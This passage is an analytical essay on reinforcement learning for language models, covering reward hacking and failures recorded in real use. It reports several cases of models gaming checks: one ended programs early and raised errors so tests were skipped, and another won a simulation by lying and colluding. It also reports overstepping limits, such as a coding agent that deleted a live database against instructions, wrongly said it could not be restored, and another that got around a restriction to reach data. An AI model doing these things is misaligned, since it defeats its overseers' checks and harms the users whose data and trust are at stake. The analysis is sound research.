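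The evidence on whether models learn to combine skills is mixed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given ones. The models then solved problems with more numbers than in training and with new arrangements of operations, though some arrangements remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on problems made from three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

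Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do at least occasionally. They don't show how far a model could improve over much longer training, in which each improvement brings harder problems within reach.

### Stating the right choice and acting otherwise

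Training on outcomes should also help with a different weakness, which the literature calls the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied it with a game in which a model chooses among buttons that pay different average rewards. A good player has to try enough buttons to find the best one. The standard method, called UCB, gives each button a score:

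score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

In this standard version, t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for untried ones, so the player tries every button before settling on a favourite.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. It worked out the right button 87% of the time. But when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

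When one button appeared many times in the record of earlier moves, the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, chose that button in up to 96% of cases, regardless of its reward. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which repeating a frequent pattern is often a good prediction.

The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models both earned more after they were trained on the rewards from the game. The smaller model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and when the record contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time instead of 70%. It also went from nearly always losing at tic-tac-toe against a very strong opponent to drawing on average. It still explored too little, but an added reward for pressing untried buttons helped considerably. After supervised training on games played by UCB, the model performed about as well as UCB itself,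 so it did not have to learn this behaviour from its own results.

The 87% and 21% come from the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, and the study does not measure the gap in that model after training. *PaperGuide* (2026) makes a small comparison of this kind, using a 7-billion-parameter model in a similar game. When the untrained version reasoned correctly, it acted on that reasoning 41.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a version trained as an agent for reading research papers. Both versions reasoned correctly in fewer than one step in six, so the results are weak evidence about capable models.

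*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested a much larger model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, on tasks that required an outside tool. It measured how often the model recognised the need for the tool but did not use it, and subtracted how often the reverse happened. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version and 2.0 for the version that reasons before answering. This suggests the gap can nearly close, although the two versions' training differed in more than one way.

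Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model may have the information that it should vary its choices but be unable to choose at random. That could explain failures in games that reward unpredictability, but not failures with UCB, which involves no randomness once the scores are known. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that accurate information about the game was still readable in the layers where the model formed its action, so the model had the information but did not fully use it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) warns that many tests cannot separate this failure from a lack of information, because they compare the model with an ideal player that has information the model lacks.

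### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton make a general case for this kind of training in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and that human ratings also limit a system because it cannot learn a better strategy if its raters don't see that the strategy is better. They want agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on what happens in the environment. People can supply such rewards by reporting results, such as whether a cake tasted good, rather than judging the recipe in advance.

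Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

The usual reply is that such learning needs a starting point, which pretraining provides. A program can learn Go from random play because every game has a winner, so even random moves produce a useful signal. Random text almost never earns a reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 20-token answer at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. A pretrained model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, which is enough to learn from.

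Experiments support the reply. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised training, every reinforcement learning run failed because the checker could not extract an answer from the base model's long, rambling responses. Other base models have learned successfully without that step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the base model is already likely enough to produce good responses.

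The reply and Silver and Sutton's argument may both be right, because the reply is about where learning starts and their argument is about how far it can go. AlphaProof is consistent with both, since human proofs made its first successes possible and the proof checker then let it learn from proofs that no human had written.

### The mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026

In 2026, models repeatedly solved problems that no person had solved, which they should not be able to do if human text set a fixed ceiling. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented new results on ten open problems. The model's work on them would have cost about $2,000 in total at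 the company's prices, and the model also translated each argument into Lean. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

The largest set came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on about one in eleven. About 45% of the papers included proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The checker, Lean, accepts only valid steps, so for those results it does not matter how convincingly the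 model writes.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning from experience. It puts a model in small, unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules, so the model has to act to discover the goal and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

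These results show that language models can do more than repeat solutions that people have already written down. They are also strong evidence that such models can work out the rules of a new situation. But they do not show which training stage produced the ability, because developers may have changed the pretraining text, the model's size, the reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning before each answer between March and November. A comparison like the one by Yue and colleagues would need the base version of Astra, which OpenAI has not released. The 30-point difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups shows that part of a score depends on the software around the model.

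### How models exploit a checker

A check is more objective than a rater's opinion, but it still measures only part of what people want. Suppose a unit test checks that a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. If one of eight attempts sorts properly, two always return 1, 2, 3, and the other five fail, the three that pass each receive an A of 1.29. The training step then pushes twice as hard towards cheating as towards sorting, because twice as many attempts cheated.

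This happened while OpenAI was training a leading model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to end a program before all the tests had run, in a way that the system recorded as success. The model also learned to raise an error that made the system skip the tests. It came to use both tricks across many programming tasks. They are shortcuts in the strict sense, because they work only as long as the flaw in the checker remains.

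Checking only the final answer can reward incorrect reasoning. In the study by Yue and colleagues, two of the six hardest AIME problems that a trained model answered correctly had no model solution with correct reasoning. This kind of check may also explain why Tülu 3 kept inventing the output of a Python library, since the model is penalized for an invented result only if the final number is wrong.

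Many checkers read only an answer inside a box, so a model can raise its score by learning to put its answer there. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any box in it contained the right answer, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They suggest that better formatting partly explains why even very small or faulty reward signals can improve test results. If a base model solves a problem but puts the answer in the wrong place, training can seem to add an ability the model already had.

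Better checkers make such tricks harder. Hidden tests with many inputs catch a function that always returns the same list, and a proof checker examines every step. But even Lean verifies only the statement it is given. If the formal version of a conjecture leaves out a condition, a valid proof may settle an easier question than the one mathematicians asked. A person still has to compare the two statements, although that is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

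### Subjects without a checker

Training on mathematics improves some other skills. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. The gains were uneven. The model's score rose from 40.1 to 43.6 on a test of Chinese exam questions and from 34.7 to 34.8 on GroundCocoa. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 9.2 to 45.7, which accounts for about 3 of the 10 points in the average gain. MMLU-Pro gives up to ten options per question, so the base model did no better than guessing. It could probably already answer many of the questions but failed to give the answers in the expected form.

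Practice in reasoning does not automatically improve a model's judgement, and some behaviour can get worse. The models that Ren and colleagues trained on long mathematical solutions complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". This was supervised training, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning.

Researchers can score all of these tests because the answers are known. Questions about a business plan, a historical interpretation or a difficult conversation usually have no known answer, so scoring them depends on people's opinions again. Informal mathematical proofs have this problem too. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI describes attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

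Silver and Sutton would use results that people report, such as how a cake tasted, where no automatic checker exists. But most people rate a chatbot's recipe before they have baked anything, and the thumbs-up ratings behind the withdrawn GPT-4o update had the same weakness. To learn from results, the developer would have to wait until the user had followed the advice and then find out what happened. This can take years for a career decision or a medical treatment, and the outcome may have had other causes.

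## Failures recorded in real use

When people follow a model's advice or let it act for them, courts, companies and journalists sometimes record what happened, mostly when it went badly. Such a record can show that a kind of failure occurs outside the laboratory and what it costs. It cannot show how often the failure occurs, because nobody writes up the uneventful cases. For court documents, the expected number of recorded cases is roughly

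C = N · m · u · d

The number of recorded cases is N × m × u × d, where N is the number of documents that people prepare with a model, m is the chance that the model invents something in a document, u is the chance that the person files it without noticing, and d is the chance that a court notices and mentions it in a decision. If N is 100,000, m is 10%, u is 20% and d is 50%, there will be 1,000 recorded cases. The total would be the same if m doubled and u halved, so researchers need logs of what the model wrote, or a comparison group, to measure m alone.

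### Invented cases in court filings

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by a generative model. Most involve citations of cases that do not exist. With a few exceptions, the database leaves out mere allegations, and it also excludes fake citations unrelated to AI. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A British tracker described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

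The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, which would mean a lower m, and this is plausible. If the use of models in legal work grew by 60% between the first and third quarters and nothing else changed, m must have halved. But lawyers who keep reading about fines may also check more carefully, which would lower u. The latest figures are also probably incomplete, because Charlotin seems to have been adding older cases along with new ones. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 in that period.

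*Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023, is still the best-known ruling. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT to support a client's injury claim against an airline, and their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned these, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also written, which contained more invented citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

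Shallow learning explains the false text fairly well. A model can learn the strict form of a citation, with two parties, a court and a year, from many thousands of examples. But the court and the point it decided are separate facts for each case, and a model that keeps answering will get some of them wrong. The fake opinions also fit the box game of Ortega and colleagues, because once "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" was on the page, it resembled a case that a lawyer had looked up.

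The rival explanation is user error and a poor tool. The lawyers' research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, so they used a chatbot as a search engine, and the judge punished them mainly for standing by the fake decisions. This explains how the false text reached the court, but not why it was false. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. We can't infer from this that specialised legal products are safer without knowing how many lawyers use them and how many use chatbots.

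The errors behind a September 2026 ruling are harder to explain by missing knowledge. The New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, $5,000 over a murder appeal brief that contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report, says that Aarons had given ChatGPT a transcript of the trial and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary". The model therefore did not have to remember anything about the trial. It may have filled gaps with details typical of murder trials, such as what the shooter was wearing. But the cause can't be determined without the logs, because the transcript was computer-generated and may have been garbled or too long for the model to read in full.

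Scientific references allow a better estimate of frequency, because researchers can check whether each cited work exists. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The number of non-existent references rose sharply once language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. The share for that year must be higher than about one in 750, because the 111 million references also include other years. The rise was steeper in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance, so ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain it. The invented references also disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent. This could happen if a model tends to produce names that were common in its training data, although people also tend to cite familiar names.

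### Medical advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports a randomized comparison involving 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written in the second person, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

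The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage, and how often the models alone chose the right course of action:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
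| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The control group named conditions correctly in a little under half of their answers, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Across the groups, about 43% of answers on the course of action were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

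The transcripts partly support the explanation that people used the models badly. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. People also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions. The rate of identifying a relevant condition fell more between the conversation and the final answer than between the model working alone and the conversation, so much of the failure happened after the model had suggested a relevant condition.

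But the models also contributed to the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, a model focused its reply on a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia". These failures look like the brittleness and reliance on surface cues that researchers find when they edit questions. The two haemorrhage replies are weak evidence of brittleness, though, because a chatbot's word choice is partly random and it might have given either answer to the same message.

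The format seems to matter even when no person is involved. The researchers had a language model play the patient, with the full scenario in its instructions, and consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far less often than the models did when they read the scenario themselves. Models trained largely on complete descriptions, such as a doctor's account or an exam question, may do worse in a chat where the facts arrive piecemeal. A simpler possibility is that the simulated patients left things out too.

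High scores on exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The models typically passed on medical licensing benchmark questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20%. These were 2024 models, and current ones would surely do better alone. It is less certain that their users would do better, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition nearly every time. The participants were also imagining symptoms they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to.

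### A model that runs a shop

Agents are systems in which a model takes actions as well as writing replies. They leave a fuller record because their mistakes show up in the accounts. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this trial, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

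The model lost money. Anthropic reports that it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had invented. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost and sold them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, the model replied that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

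This looks like the gap researchers have measured in simple games, where a model states the right choice but doesn't act on it. The model could explain why the discount was a bad idea, but the next friendly request for one resembled many exchanges in which the helpful reply was to agree. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree. The model did not learn from its losses because its weights stayed fixed throughout.

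Missing tools and memory are a serious rival explanation. The shop's full history did not fit into the text the model could read at once, so the model depended on its own notes. Any decision left out of the notes was lost, and the discounts may have returned simply because the decision to end them was never recorded.

The second phase partly tested this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes giving newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, a customer database, a proper web browser and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The prompts also made the model check prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. The shop grew to three cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Many of the early failures were therefore fixable without a new kind of training or a model built for shopkeeping. But Anthropic changed the model,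 the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The remaining failures mostly involved unusual requests. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper and a second AI agent acting as its chief executive were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Fixing a price in advance is usually legal and often sensible, so this case, like the car wash, is a rare exception to a common pattern. Few human shopkeepers would have known the law either. A better example of failing to use common knowledge is the shopkeeper's offer of $10 an hour to a would-be security guard, well below California's minimum wage.

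Customers who set out to trick the agent still succeeded. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* ran the test in their newsroom and talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Later trials put models in charge of whole businesses. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, which in August 2026 dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The shop was losing money in September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. An AI-run café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the cost of running the model equals or exceeds the takings, Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running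 a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. These losses are weak evidence of shallow learning, because many small shops and cafés fail under human managers and neither trial has a comparable business run by a person. The forgotten policy is stronger evidence, though it again suggests a problem with memory as much as with understanding.

In July 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulated year of running vending machines. A TechCrunch post that LampLighter (2026) shared in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* describes Claude Opus 5 as the best performer yet, and says it achieved this by lying and colluding. Excessive niceness is therefore not a fixed property of language models. The result also shows that a model could succeed in the simulation without behaving as an owner would want a real manager to behave.

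### Software agents that do damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure and wrote that it had ignored explicit instructions. It also incorrectly told him that the data could not be restored.

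One explanation is that the agent applied a common pattern to a rare exception. Programmers often wipe and rebuild a database during development, when it holds only test data, and the commands look the same when the data are real. A rival explanation is that the agent had access it should never have had. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, and nothing enforced Lemkin's ban on changes, which was only a sentence in the prompt. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate the databases.

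The agent's confession is weak evidence that it knew beforehand that the deletion was harmful. By then, its prompt showed that the database was empty and included Lemkin's complaint, and a model needs little understanding to call that a disaster. A more informative test would ask the model about the action in a separate prompt that leaves out the result, and then give it the task. If the model called the deletion harmful and still carried it out, the test would show that a model's stated knowledge doesn't always determine its actions, but it wouldn't explain why.

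Less dramatic cases are probably more typical. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact. In some of these cases, the model got past an obstacle to finishing its task, as one would expect if training had rewarded finishing the task and seldom penalised the way the model did it. The report covers only cases Anthropic has identified so far, so it gives no rate.

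### What safeguards achieve

Retrieval, in which a model searches for documents before it answers, is the usual remedy for invented facts. In the medical trial, Command R+ searched the internet and the other two models did not. It named a relevant condition in conversation slightly more often than they did, but search was not enough to help its users, who were still worse at naming conditions than the control group. The three models also differ in many other ways, so the trial does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

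The evidence for compulsory checking is stronger. Anthropic says that one of its most effective changes was requiring the shopkeeper to look up costs and delivery times. The shopkeeper then quoted higher prices and longer waits, and both were more realistic. There is no separate figure for the effect on profit.

Supervision by a second model was less useful. Anthropic reports that after the AI chief executive began supervising the shopkeeper, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots, so the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive.

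Human reviewers miss many errors they aren't looking for. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals' procedures caught only a fraction of the invented references, even though anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

Requiring a person to confirm irreversible steps seems the most obvious way to stop an agent from deleting a database. Project Vend cannot show how well this works, because its AI shopkeeper never had direct access to a payment system and every purchase went through a person. A proper test would compare the same agent with and without the confirmation step, and count both the harmful actions that people stopped and those they approved out of habit.
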